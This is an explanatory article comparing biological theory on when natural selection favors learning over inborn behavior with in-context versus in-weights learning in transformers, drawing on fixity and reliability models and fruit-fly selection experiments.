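# When selection favors learning over hardwired behavior, in evolution and in transformer training

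## Two places to store a response: genes or experience, weights or context

An animal can inherit a useful response, because natural selection built it into the genes of its ancestors, or learn it from its own experience. Evolutionary biologists have worked out when selection should favor learning over inherited behavior. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, can also acquire a response in two ways. Training can store an answer in the network's weights, or it can produce a network that finds the answer in the text it receives. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) proposes that the biological theory predicts which of these a transformer will come to rely on.

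### Genes and experience

Evolution is change across generations in how common different types are in a population. Natural selection causes such change when individuals differ in ways that they pass on and some of those differences lead to more surviving offspring. It can produce a useful behavior without any animal having to discover that the behavior helps. For example, many animals blink from birth when a puff of air hits the eye. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* explains that ancestors with this reflex were more likely to survive and pass on their genes. A behavior that the genes fix and that the animal shows without any relevant experience is an inborn response, also called "innate" or "hardwired".

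Learning happens within one lifetime. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019), in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, define it as gaining new information, abilities or responses through experience. Sticklebacks, which are small fish, learn to process food more efficiently by trying different behaviors and keeping the ones that work best. What a stickleback learns this way is not stored in its genes, so its offspring inherit the ability to learn but have to find the best behaviors themselves.

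Learning is one form of plasticity, the capacity of one genotype (the set of genes an individual carries) to produce different traits in different conditions. Many traits are not plastic. For example, all zebras have stripes, whatever conditions they grow up in.

The classic example of plasticity is the water flea *Daphnia*, a small crustacean that lives in ponds and lakes. Females reproduce mostly without males, and their daughters are clones. This makes the animal useful because a laboratory can raise genetically identical individuals in different conditions and attribute any difference between them to the conditions (Ebert 2022, *Daphnia as a versatile model system in ecology and evolution*).

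In *Thwarting predators?*, Horstmann, Tollrian and Weiss (2021) kept a clone of *Daphnia lumholtzi* from Louisiana in one-liter beakers, 20 animals to a beaker. For eight hours a day, they hung a stickleback in a net cage in some of the beakers. The fish could not eat the water fleas, but its chemical traces, called kairomones, reached them. The exposed animals grew a pointed helmet and a longer tail spine. Ridges at the sides of the head also stuck out further, which made animals about 1.5 millimeters long some 0.2 millimeters wider. Members of the same clone in beakers without a fish kept the plainer form. The team deliberately measured strongly changed individuals, so the figures show the possible change in body shape rather than the typical one. They suspect that the cross-shaped outline jams in the mouth of a small fish. Ku and colleagues note that the plain form saves energy in water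 without predators.

Some *Daphnia* species grow armor, such as a helmet, when they detect predators. Frankenhuis and colleagues class this as a cue-driven switch. The animal gets the information about predators from its surroundings, but its genes already specify the response, so it doesn't learn to grow armor. The stickleback has no such inherited instruction for its food and has to find the better behavior by trial.

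*Daphnia* also adapts more slowly, through genetic change over generations. A pond made in 1970 at Oud-Heverlee in Belgium had no plankton-eating fish in its first years. People stocked it heavily with them between 1976 and 1979, then less and less. *Extensive standing genetic variation from a small number of founders* compares the genomes of *Daphnia magna* from these three periods. An earlier study of the same lines found that 13 of 14 traits had evolved as the threat from fish rose and fell. The pond population changed genetically over 16 years, whereas the animals in the laboratory beakers changed their bodies within one lifetime while their genes stayed the same.

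### Weights and context

A transformer turns a sequence into a prediction. In a language model, the sequence is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token. Its context is the text or examples in its input when it makes a prediction. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how input becomes output. GPT-3, which OpenAI's Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion weights.

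The network first represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, that encodes the token and its position. Then comes attention, the operation that passes information from one token to another. For each token *i*, the network compares its vector with the vectors of the tokens up to that point and gives each of them a share; the shares add up to 1. It uses the shares to form a weighted average and adds the result to the token's own vector:

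$$z_i = x_i + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, V x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token *j*, $a_{ij}$ is the share that token *j* receives from token *i*, and $V$ is a matrix of weights. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes attention as an averaging step in which the tokens interact. A large model repeats this step through many layers, with other processing in between, and converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) traces these steps in a network that continues strings of digits and plus signs and is small enough to plot. Adding the attention term moves each token's vector into the region of the plot that corresponds to the correct continuation.

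After training, $V$ is the same for every text, but the shares $a_{ij}$ depend on the tokens present. This lets a network with frozen weights respond to what a particular text contains.

Training sets the weights. The network predicts a token in a training text, and a number called the loss measures how bad the prediction was. For language models this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If the text continues with "Budapest" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. It calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

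$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

$\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Each update, usually computed on a batch of examples, is one training step, and training consists of a great many steps.

A trained model can therefore get an answer from its weights or its context. A language model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest", an example from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). The prompt doesn't contain the answer, but texts in the training data did, and gradient descent stored the association in the weights. Solving a task from associations stored in the weights during training is called in-weights learning (IWL).

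A model must instead get the meaning of a made-up word from its context. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a definition of "Gigamuru", supposedly a type of Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a Gigamuru that was a gift from an uncle and a pleasure to play at home. The prompt also included other invented words with sample sentences, which showed how to reply, but only the definition gave the meaning of "Gigamuru". Solving a task from information in the context, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning (ICL). *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes ICL from IWL by speed. ICL needs a few examples and no gradient updates, whereas IWL is slow and needs many updates.

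Many answers draw on both weights and context. When the prompt explained that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 produced the past tense "screeghed". The meaning came from the prompt and the English past tense from training. To find out which source decides an answer, researchers write prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu and colleagues (2023) stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model answers "Warsaw" if it relies on its weights and "London" if it relies on the context.

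"Learning" is a loose term for what GPT-3 does in context, because the effects don't last. An animal keeps what it has learned for days or years, but GPT-3 starts a new context with no more information about Gigamurus than it had before the last one.

### How the two cases correspond

The comparison between animals and transformers pairs a slow process with a slow one and a fast process with a fast one.

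| Evolution | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Generation | Training step |
| Genotype | Weights |
| Lifetime | Context |
| Inborn response | In-weights learning |
| Learning | In-context learning |

Ku and colleagues illustrate the analogy with the water flea *Daphnia*. The same genotype produces a helmet when a chemical cue is present and no helmet when it is absent, much as the same weights produce different answers to different prompts. They compare in-context learning with plasticity as a whole, of which learning is only a part. This broader comparison has some merit, because Brown and colleagues left open whether a model that receives a few examples learns a new task from scratch or recognizes one it had already learned in training. They thought this might vary by task, since nonsense words seem to be learned from the examples, while the ability to translate must come from training. A model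 that only recognizes a task resembles the water flea, which has a ready-made program for armor, while a model that works out a new rule from the examples in its prompt is closer to the stickleback.

Ku and colleagues draw the correspondence at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system faces and the logic of its solution. They do not claim that the workings of a transformer are equivalent to an animal's genetic or developmental pathways. Gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight, whereas natural selection can act only on the variants that mutation and recombination supply. A theory about when learning is favored might still apply to both if it depends only on what information is available and on which timescale, but experiments must determine how far it applies.

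Natural selection produces both inborn responses and the ability to learn, just as training produces both stored facts and the ability to read facts from the context. A stickleback can learn to handle food only because selection on its ancestors shaped the machinery for learning. Frankenhuis and colleagues describe this as a division of labor, in which selection shapes the learning mechanism and the growing animal uses it to find out how to behave. Similarly, whatever circuit a transformer uses to look up the definition of "Gigamuru" in the prompt consists of weights set by gradient descent.

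Machine-learning researchers call this arrangement meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes it as nested timescales, in which learning on the longer one makes learning on the shorter one more efficient. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, spells out the structure with a well-known algorithm, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. It looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a single step of gradient descent on any one task *t* already gives a low loss:

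$$\min_\theta \sum_t L_t(\phi_t), \qquad \phi_t = \theta - \eta\, \nabla L_t(\theta)$$

The inner loop, which computes $\phi_t$, corresponds to learning within a life, and the outer loop, which searches for $\theta$, corresponds to evolution. Brown and colleagues call the inner loop of a language model "in-context learning". This inner loop differs in that it changes no weights and happens as the text passes through the layers.

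Experimenters can deliberately train a model's weights to support learning from context. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on short sets of sentences. The sentences in each set shared a word, which the researchers replaced throughout with a placeholder. The placeholder might stand for "ski" in one set and for something unrelated in the next. Because it had no fixed meaning for the weights to store, the models could reduce their loss much further only by learning to infer the meaning from the sentences in each set.

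Ordinary language models face no such pressure toward in-context learning (ICL). Chan and colleagues point out that neither the transformer's architecture nor its training objective was designed with ICL in mind. Gradient descent favors whatever lowers the loss, and often more than one mechanism would. Suppose a training text names Budapest as the capital of Hungary in its first paragraph and again in its fifth. The model could predict the second mention from a fact stored in its weights or with a circuit that retrieves the word from the first paragraph. Similarly, natural selection could often give an animal either the right behavior or the ability to learn it. Biologists' answer, in brief, is that selection favors the ability to learn when the best response varies but an individual's own experience still predicts it.

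## When learning beats an inborn response: the theory and its tests in fruit flies

Learning doesn't help an animal when its environment never changes, or when the environment changes so randomly that past experience can't predict what comes next. Suppose one of two fruits is always poisonous. Once selection has built an inborn aversion to it, an animal with that aversion never gets sick, whereas a learner has to get sick at least once to find out. If the poisonous fruit instead changes at random from meal to meal, an animal that avoids whatever made it sick yesterday does no better than one that ignores the experience.

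Learning can beat an inborn response only between these extremes, so the theory needs a measure of how well experience predicts the best action, which biologists call reliability. In *Memory and the value of social information in foraging bumble bees*, Abts and Dunlap (2022) varied reliability using twelve foam flowers, six orange and six yellow. They pinned dried bees to half the flowers of each color. In one treatment, the flowers with pinned bees held sugar water and the rest held plain water, so the presence of another bee was a completely reliable cue and color was no better than chance. In the other treatment, color was the cue that predicted sugar.

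### Change and regularity

In 1991 the behavioral ecologist David Stephens published a model that separates how much conditions persist within a lifetime from how much they persist between generations. The model also includes payoffs, because an animal gains little from tracking the better of two foods if the worse one is almost as good.

Biologists usually say that selection favors learning when the environment varies between generations but is predictable within them. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, describe this as the general consensus. Stephens's result allows the change to come either between generations or within them, but the regularity must come within a lifetime, because an animal's experience can guide its later choices only while it is alive.

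Change within a lifetime can be enough to favor learning, even when every generation starts in the same conditions and faces the same odds. Suppose an animal lives for 20 days and chooses between foods A and B every day. A is always the good food on the first day, and after that the good food stays the same from one day to the next with a probability of 0.9. An animal with an inborn preference for A chooses correctly on about 62% of days, because B becomes almost as likely to be the good food as the days pass. An animal that starts with A and then always eats whatever was good the day before chooses correctly on 90.5% of days. (A bad meal reveals that the other food was the good one.) If the good food instead had an even chance of changing every night, both animals would be right on 52.5% of days, and selection would favor the inborn preference if learning had any drawback.

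Regularity can include predictable change. A flower that a bird has just emptied will probably have little nectar a minute later, so the bird can learn from its success there to look elsewhere. Some birds tend to move on after finding food, a strategy known as "win-shift".

The need for change and the need for regularity conflict. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with an arctic fox. In early spring the fox may come across a reindeer that has starved to death. The carcass is a huge meal, but such finds are so rare and haphazard that one gives the fox little information about where to look for the next. A few months later the fox hunts for eggs and chicks on a bird cliff. It finds food often, some parts of the cliff may be easier to hunt than others, and the supply shifts during the season.

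Their simulation covers the range between the carcass and the cliff. Foragers search for food in patches, deplete them as they eat, and have to decide when to move on. One type leaves a patch when the time it takes to find a unit of food exceeds an inborn threshold. The learner also inherits a threshold $\tau$ but revises it after each patch:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = (1-u)\,\tau_{\text{old}} + u\,\bar{n}$$

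Here $\bar{n}$ is the average time per unit of food in the latest patch, including the journey there, and $u$ is the weight the learner gives to new experience. With $u = 0$, the learner is the same as the forager with the fixed threshold. The team ran 2,000 individuals through a season of 4,000 time steps for each combination of conditions, and measured the value of learning as the difference in foraging performance between the two types.

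Learning worked most efficiently where food arrived steadily in small amounts, the supply hardly changed over the season and the patches were similar. But it was most valuable where the supply changed and the patches differed, because a fixed threshold works badly there. When food came rarely and in large amounts, foragers that judged a patch by what they had found in it could do worse than foragers that stayed for a set time regardless of what they found. The foragers that relied on their finds left rich patches too early after a run of bad luck.

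Eliassen and colleagues also cite two related species of parasitic wasp as an example from nature. When searching for a host that is spread evenly, both species follow a simple routine regardless of what they find. When one of them, *Cotesia glomerata*, searches for a host that lives in dense clusters, it adjusts its behavior to its recent finds, which in those conditions help predict what is nearby.

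### The fixity and reliability rule

In a simpler version of the theory, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) compared learning with an inborn response using two probabilities. Fixity, $f$, is the probability that the best action for the ancestors is also best for the present generation. Reliability, $r$, is the probability that an individual's experience points to the best action for it.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the ancestors did best with A. Choosing correctly earns 1 and choosing wrongly earns 0. An animal that always does A earns $f$ on average. An animal that does whatever its experience points to earns $r$, minus a cost $c$ for whatever learning takes out of it in energy, time or lifespan. Selection should therefore favor learning when

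$$r - c > f$$

It might seem that a clever animal could do better by weighing its inborn bias against its experience. With a single experience and no cost, it can't. If the experience points to A, bias and experience agree and there is nothing to decide. The only interesting case is an experience that points to B. Such an experience comes about in two ways. B may really be best, which has probability $1-f$, and the experience is correct, which has probability $r$. Or A is best, with probability $f$, and the experience is misleading, with probability $1-r$. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that B is best:

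$$P(\text{B best} \mid \text{experience points to B}) = \frac{r(1-f)}{r(1-f) + (1-r)f}$$

The animal should switch to B if this is more than one half, which requires $r(1-f) > (1-r)f$. Multiplying out gives $r - rf > f - rf$, which simplifies to $r > f$. The animal should therefore override its inborn bias exactly when its experience is more reliable than that bias.

With $f = 0.7$ and $r = 0.8$, for example, the chance that B is best after an experience that favors B is 0.24 out of 0.38, or about 63%, so the animal should follow its experience. With $f = 0.9$ and the same $r$, the chance is 31%, so the animal should stick with A even though its experience is right four times out of five.

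Several experiences can overturn a bias that one can't. If $n$ independent experiences all point to B, the condition becomes

$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{n} > \frac{f}{1-f}$$

For $f = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 9. With a reliability of 0.8, the left-hand side is 4 after one experience and 16 after two, so two experiences are enough to justify switching. This holds only if errors in the experiences are independent. If the good food changed after the animal had these experiences, they are all misleading for the same reason, and ten give no more evidence than one.

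The rule also explains why change alone is a poor predictor of when learning evolves. The table shows the average payoffs for the four most extreme combinations, with a learning cost of 0.05.

| | Ancestors' action is best half the time ($f = 0.5$) | Ancestors' action is always best ($f = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience is uninformative ($r = 0.5$) | Inborn 0.50, learning 0.45 | Inborn 1.00, learning 0.45 |
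| Experience is always right ($r = 1$) | Inborn 0.50, learning 0.95 | Inborn 1.00, learning 0.95 |

Selection favors learning in only one of the four cases, where the best action changes between generations and experience reliably shows which action is best. When experience is uninformative, selection works against learning even if the world changes a great deal from generation to generation. Learning also has no advantage when the ancestors' action is always best, however reliable experience is.

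### The price of a short life

Inexperience has a price of its own, because an animal has to act before it has learned anything. Take $f = 0.7$ and $r = 0.8$ again, and suppose that the learner has to make two trial choices at even odds before its experience is of any use. Over a life of ten choices, it averages

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 + 8 \times 0.8}{10} = 0.74$$

This beats the 0.70 of the inborn response. Over a life of only four choices, the learner averages $(2 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.8)/4 = 0.65$ and loses. The two draw level at six choices. In general, a learner that needs $n$ trial choices comes out ahead only if it makes more than

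$$\frac{n\,(r - 0.5)}{r - f}$$

choices in its life. The denominator makes a narrow advantage in reliability nearly worthless to short-lived animals. If $r$ were 0.71 instead of 0.8, the learner would need more than 42 choices to come out ahead.

A learner can avoid much of this loss by using its inborn preference, rather than a coin toss, to make its two trial choices. If it still finds out what it needs to know, it is right 70% of the time while learning and averages 0.75 even over four choices. The learners in the simulation by Eliassen and colleagues start this way, with an inherited threshold that they later revise. The strategy's success depends on what the trial choices reveal. An animal that only ever eats A may never discover that B has become the better food.

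### Thirty generations of fruit flies

Comparisons between living species can hardly test the rule, because nobody knows what fixity and reliability their ancestors faced. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) raises this problem and adds that even present-day change is often hard to identify and measure. It also reports that theorists mean markedly different things by "change", so a field study that supports one model may have little bearing on another. Experimental evolution avoids the problem of unknown conditions, because researchers set the conditions themselves and observe what evolves over many generations.

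Fruit flies suit this approach because they breed fast and because a female's choice of where to lay her eggs can depend on what she has learned. *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics* (Versace, 2015) describes the method. Females first encounter a palatable food with one smell, such as orange juice, and an unpleasant food with another, such as apple juice. Later, they choose between the two smells when they lay their eggs. Flies that remember which smell came with which food should lay more eggs on the medium that smells like the palatable one. The experimenters then select the eggs that will found the next generation.

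Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept only the eggs laid on the medium whose smell had never been paired with the unpleasant food. After about 15 generations, the share of good learners had risen in the selected populations but not in the control populations. Flies therefore carry enough inherited variation in learning for selection to act on. But acting on experience was always advantageous in this experiment, so it could not show when selection would favor an inborn response.

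Dunlap and Stephens (2009) directly varied fixity and reliability in an egg-laying experiment. Fixity is how regularly the same medium is the right place to lay from one generation to the next, and reliability is how regularly the first phase points a fly to the right medium. A population gains from an inborn preference for one smell when fixity is high and reliability is low, and from learning from the first phase when fixity is low and reliability is high.

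The populations evolved for 30 generations. Dunlap's dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), reports that the interaction of the two variables determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. The effect of each variable depended on the level of the other, as the rule predicts. In the table above, raising reliability from 0.5 to 1 makes learning the better strategy when fixity is low, but learning remains the worse strategy when fixity is high. An experiment that varied only how often the right medium changed could have missed this interaction and might have supported the looser idea that change favors learning.

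The design also fits the one-experience version of the rule unusually well. The flies had a single exposure phase and then chose between two options, and their choice affected which genes the next generation would carry. The design does not test the calculations about lifespan, which concern animals that choose repeatedly as they gain experience.

### Why some things are easier to learn

Animals are predisposed to learn some connections much more readily than others, which is called prepared learning. In the best-known example, the Garcia effect, rats easily associate stomach illness with something they tasted earlier, but not with a light or a sound. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* gives the usual evolutionary explanation, that in nature taste is far more likely than light or sound to be connected with stomach illness.

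This explanation extends the reliability rule by giving each kind of experience its own $r$. If smells have predicted bad food for many generations and colors have not, selection should favor animals that learn readily from smells and pay little attention to colors. The explanation is plausible for rats, but it relies on a guess about their ancestors' environment.

Dunlap and Stephens (2014) ran an experiment in which flies could learn to connect quinine, a bitter substance, with an odor or a color. The researchers varied the reliability of both connections in a full factorial design, combining every level of one with every level of the other. After 40 generations, Dunlap-Lehtilä reports, flies from populations with reliable odors learned better about odors than about colors, while flies from populations with reliable colors showed the opposite pattern. Because the experimenters set each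 population's evolutionary history, the difference can't be an accident of which species were compared.

Abts and Dunlap note that a long history of uninformative connections could also make an association harder to learn, which researchers call contrapreparedness. An animal that learns from uninformative cues makes mistakes that one that ignores them avoids, so selection could weaken this kind of learning as well as strengthen the useful kind.

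Much older breeding experiments had suggested that selection can change what animals learn from, though without a theory about reliability. In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologist Robert Tryon bred rats for making few or many errors in a maze. Krechevsky (1933) studied how such rats approached the task. According to Versace, the line that made few errors typically relied on spatial strategies, such as turning left or right, while the "dull" line, which made many, used visual features such as light and dark. Breeding for good maze performance had therefore favored one source of information over another, and the "dull" rats were not simply worse at learning everything.

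In the bumblebee experiment with the foam flowers, Abts and Dunlap asked whether preparedness extends to memory. They reasoned that if evolution has prepared bees to learn from other bees, they should remember such lessons longer. The bees learned at a similar speed whether the pinned bees or the colors marked the sugar, but they remembered what they had learned from the pinned bees better both four and eight hours after training. This fits the idea, although the experiment tested only 41 bees, six to eight in each combination of training and delay, and did not control what their ancestors had experienced. The fly experiments provide much stronger evidence that reliability over generations causes preparedness.

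### How much the fly experiments can carry

When Dunlap and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2019, few studies had directly tested when learning evolves, and the same two researchers had run both fly experiments that manipulated reliability. Dunlap's laboratory reports on its website, Cognition on the Wing, that the evolved fly populations were lost when the pandemic shut the laboratory down, so they can't be tested further. The group is publishing the data it has and planning new selection experiments.

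*Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* (Vinton and colleagues, 2025) tests the wider theory of plasticity in flies. The researchers kept some populations at a constant 27°C, put others through a regular daily cycle of six degrees above and below that, and exposed a third group to the same range of temperatures in an order they reshuffled every week. At three points during the experiment, they tested flies at five temperatures between 23 and 31°C. Because a fly's response to heat may depend on the temperature it grew up in, they also raised some flies for two generations at 27°C before testing them. Differences that persist after those two generations are much more likely to be genetic.

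Vinton and colleagues conclude that flies adapted to predictable and unpredictable temperatures in different ways. This supports the idea that the pattern of variation matters as well as its amount. It is weaker evidence about learning, because a fly's body can adjust to heat without trial and error, much as a water flea grows its helmet.

A population may also be unable to evolve the strategy that selection should favor. The fixity and reliability rule compares the payoffs of two strategies and assumes that suitable genetic variants are available, which biologists call the phenotypic gambit. Versace warns against relying on this assumption because some species lack the variants they would need to adapt to new conditions, and a gene that improves one trait may damage another.

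For learning in fruit flies, the gambit looks fairly safe. Versace describes an experiment by Cressy and colleagues (2014) with flies that carried a disabled version of *rutabaga*, a gene normally needed to learn about odors. Although the flies had little other genetic variation, selection restored their ability to learn within a few generations. Eight of the 23 variable sites in the genome contributed to the recovery. No single combination of variants took over in any of the three populations, so different combinations could apparently restore the ability.

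### Too many situations to inherit

In a model by Dridi and Lehmann, learning can beat inborn responses even when nothing changes between generations, if the animal faces more situations than it can store inborn responses for. Every situation in the model has one right response, which is the same for parents and offspring, so fixity is 1. This result is the strongest challenge to the usual summary, under which learning should lose when fixity is 1.

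The animal meets one stimulus at a time, out of $N$ possible ones. A stimulus is anything that calls for a response, such as a predator or a kind of food. Stimuli come in blocks, as they would for an animal that stays in one place for a while. At each step, a new block of $B$ stimuli replaces the current one with probability $h$, and the animal then meets a random stimulus from the current block. Its memory has $m$ slots, of which $g$ hold inborn responses and the rest are free for learning. The animal forgets a learned stimulus if it does not come up again within $m - g$ steps.

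An inborn response always earns the full payoff $\pi_C$. A learned response earns $\pi_L$, which can be lower, and a random guess at an unknown stimulus earns $\pi_U$, which is at most $\pi_L$. If $P_L(g)$ is the probability that a stimulus without an inborn response is in the learned part of memory, the average payoff is

$$W(g) = \frac{g}{N}\,\pi_C + \left(1 - \frac{g}{N}\right)\Big[P_L(g)\,\pi_L + \big(1 - P_L(g)\big)\,\pi_U\Big]$$

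Each extra inborn response guarantees the right action for one more stimulus and shortens the animal's memory for all the others.

Suppose the payoff is 1 for an inborn response, 0.9 for a learned one and 0.5 for a guess, and the animal has ten slots in a world of 1,000 stimuli. If it fills all ten with inborn responses, it has the right response in 1% of encounters and guesses in the rest, so its average payoff is 0.505. If it instead leaves all ten free for learning, and stimuli come in blocks of five and the block rarely changes, the chance that it has met the present stimulus within the last ten steps is $1 - (4/5)^{10}$, or about 89%. Its average payoff is then about 0.86. In a world of only ten stimuli, however, ten inborn responses cover every stimulus, and the average payoff is 1.

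In this model, learning still needs regularity within a life to be favored. If the blocks contained 500 stimuli instead of five, the animal would almost never meet the same one twice before forgetting it, and learning would earn about 0.51. The model drops the other condition in the usual summary, much as Stephens's result did, but for a different reason. Stephens allowed the change to come within a life, while Dridi and Lehmann don't need the right response to change at all.

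Their conclusion depends on memory being limited and on inborn and learned responses competing for the same slots. They concede that the two need not be stored in the same nerve cells, but defend the assumption as reflecting a trade-off in the body's resources. If inborn responses took few resources to add, the case for learning would be weaker. But the model also puts learning at a disadvantage by assuming that inborn responses are never wrong and that the animal has no long-term memory.

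Dridi and Lehmann also object that in most earlier models, including the one by Dunlap and Stephens, a learner competes with an animal that can perform only one inborn action. Real animals often have many inborn responses, each to its own stimulus, such as fear at the sight of a predator. Learning probably evolved in animals that already had such responses, so it had to outperform a flexible set of inborn reactions. An environment that merely varies within a lifetime is not enough to favor learning over those reactions.

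### When one mistake costs more than the other

The rule that $r$ must exceed $f$ treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. Fleeing from a harmless rustle wastes some energy, while ignoring a predator may be fatal. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, examine how such differences affect the use of information. Their example is the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, which responds to touch by swimming away fast. Some jellyfish have a dedicated system for detecting predators, and others can't detect them at all.

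An animal that ignores information can protect itself by always fleeing. An animal that uses information stays put when it senses no predator, which saves energy but exposes it to danger whenever its senses fail. Let $p$ be the probability that a predator is present. Let $v_{\text{flee}}$ be the benefit of fleeing rather than staying when there is a predator, and $v_{\text{stay}}$ the benefit of staying when there is none. Turner and colleagues define the complexity of the environment as the ratio

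$$C = \frac{(1-p)\,v_{\text{stay}}}{p\,v_{\text{flee}}}$$

A value near 1 means that the two kinds of mistake are about equally costly overall, so it matters to tell the situations apart. A value near 0 means that the environment is regular, in the sense that one action is nearly always the safer bet. Apart from the cost of the sense organs, using information pays if

$$C \times P(\text{stay} \mid \text{no predator}) > P(\text{stay} \mid \text{predator})$$

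The fixity and reliability rule is a special case. If the stakes are equal and the animal's senses are right with probability $r$ whether or not there is a predator, the condition becomes $(1-p)\,r > p\,(1-r)$, which simplifies to $r > p$. Here $p$ corresponds to fixity, because it is the probability that the blanket response is correct. If missing a predator is worse than fleeing for nothing, the required reliability is higher.

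An inborn bias can make poor information worth using. If $C$ is 0.25 and the animal's senses are weak, an unbiased threshold might lead it to stay put correctly in 69% of cases without a predator and wrongly in 31% of cases with one. A quarter of 69 is about 17, which is less than 31, so the animal would do better to flee every time. If the threshold shifts so that a much fainter touch triggers escape, the same senses might let the animal stay in 31% of safe cases and only 6.7% of dangerous ones. A quarter of 31 is about 7.7, which is slightly more than 6.7, so using the senses is now better than always fleeing. Turner and colleagues conclude that the transition to using information can happen only if such a bias makes up for unreliable senses. They use the same reasoning to explain why animals with excellent senses still disregard good information when one kind of mistake is very harmful.

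Their model leaves out learning, since genes set both the threshold and the quality of the senses. *Effect of environmental variation on the benefits of learning* (Zhou and Xue, 2026) adds learning to a similar recognition problem. Brood parasites such as cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts may use visual cues to identify the foreign eggs and throw them out. Because eggs vary in appearance, a host can learn from experience to recognize foreign eggs better. For example, a reed warbler might inherit how readily it throws out a suspicious egg but learn which eggs look suspicious.

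### Shared mistakes and crowded food

The simple rule also compares averages, which can hide large differences in how populations grow. Suppose that animals that choose correctly leave two surviving offspring each, and animals that choose wrongly leave half an offspring on average. With an inborn response and $f = 0.7$, the whole population is right in seven generations out of ten and wrong in three. It doubles seven times and halves three times, ending up 16 times as large. Now suppose that animals learn instead, with $r = 0.6$, and make their mistakes independently. In every generation 60% of them are right, so the population grows by a factor of 1.4 and is about 29 times as large after ten generations. The learners' population grows more, even though their experience is less reliable than the inborn response, because they never all fail at once. If misleading events fooled all the learners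 together, their population would grow only fourfold, far less than with the inborn response. A measure of reliability therefore has to account for which animals make mistakes and when.

Competition adds another difficulty, because an animal's environment includes other learners. In the early 1980s the biologist Calvin Harley analyzed learning among competitors and concluded that a learning rule could be stable in evolution only if it led animals to the stable strategy for their competition. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* criticizes this analysis for treating the behavior of the other animals as a fixed average when they are learning too. For example, a gull can benefit from learning that fishing boats throw scraps overboard at a certain dock, but if every gull in the harbor learns this, each may find less food there than elsewhere. The reliability of experience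 therefore depends on how many other animals are acting on the same experience, and learning can become less advantageous as it spreads through a population.

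## What learning costs, and how a learned response becomes inborn

When the best action never changes and experience always reveals it, $f$ and $r$ are both 1, and an inborn response beats learning only by $c$, the cost of learning. Whether selection should replace learning with inborn responses in a stable environment therefore depends on what this cost consists of and when an animal incurs it.

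### Errors, information and upkeep

An inexperienced animal makes mistakes and wastes time, which matters most when its life is short. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, gives the examples of bumblebees, which need practice to handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and of young birds that die because they are not yet good at gathering food.

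Collecting information takes time and energy and adds risk, even for an animal that makes no mistakes. *Costs and limits of phenotypic plasticity* (DeWitt, Sih and Wilson, 1998) includes information gathering in its general account of the costs of plastic traits. A bird that inspects a second feeding site loses time it could have spent eating at the first, and a hawk may catch it on the way. The bird also uses energy to process and store what it learns.

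Upkeep is the energy and other resources an animal needs to grow and maintain the machinery for learning, whether or not it uses that machinery. Kawecki notes in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that the human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and up to half in infants.

An animal that inherits the right response immediately avoids the errors and sampling involved in learning it. But its lineage still has to maintain the machinery for learning until later generations lose it.

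### Breeding flies that learn faster

To measure the upkeep of learning, researchers need animals that differ in learning ability but otherwise share the same history. Mery and Kawecki (2002) produced such animals by selecting fruit flies for learning. They started with about 2,000 flies caught in Basel and set up eight selected and eight control populations, with 150 adults in each generation. The flies could lay eggs on an orange or pineapple medium for nine hours in the dark, and the researchers put in fresh dishes every three hours.

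In the selected populations, one medium contained bitter quinine for the first three hours. The 250 eggs that founded the next generation were laid on the other medium during the last three hours, when neither contained quinine. The bitter medium was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones, so an inborn preference for either fruit would have led flies to the wrong medium every other generation. The control flies never encountered quinine.

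In further tests, the selected flies shifted their preference after a single 45-minute exposure to a bitter medium, whereas control flies needed 135 or 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. After 315 minutes both groups avoided the bitter medium equally, which makes it unlikely that the selected flies disliked quinine more. The selected flies also remembered what they had learned for at least three hours, while the control flies showed no sign of remembering after two.

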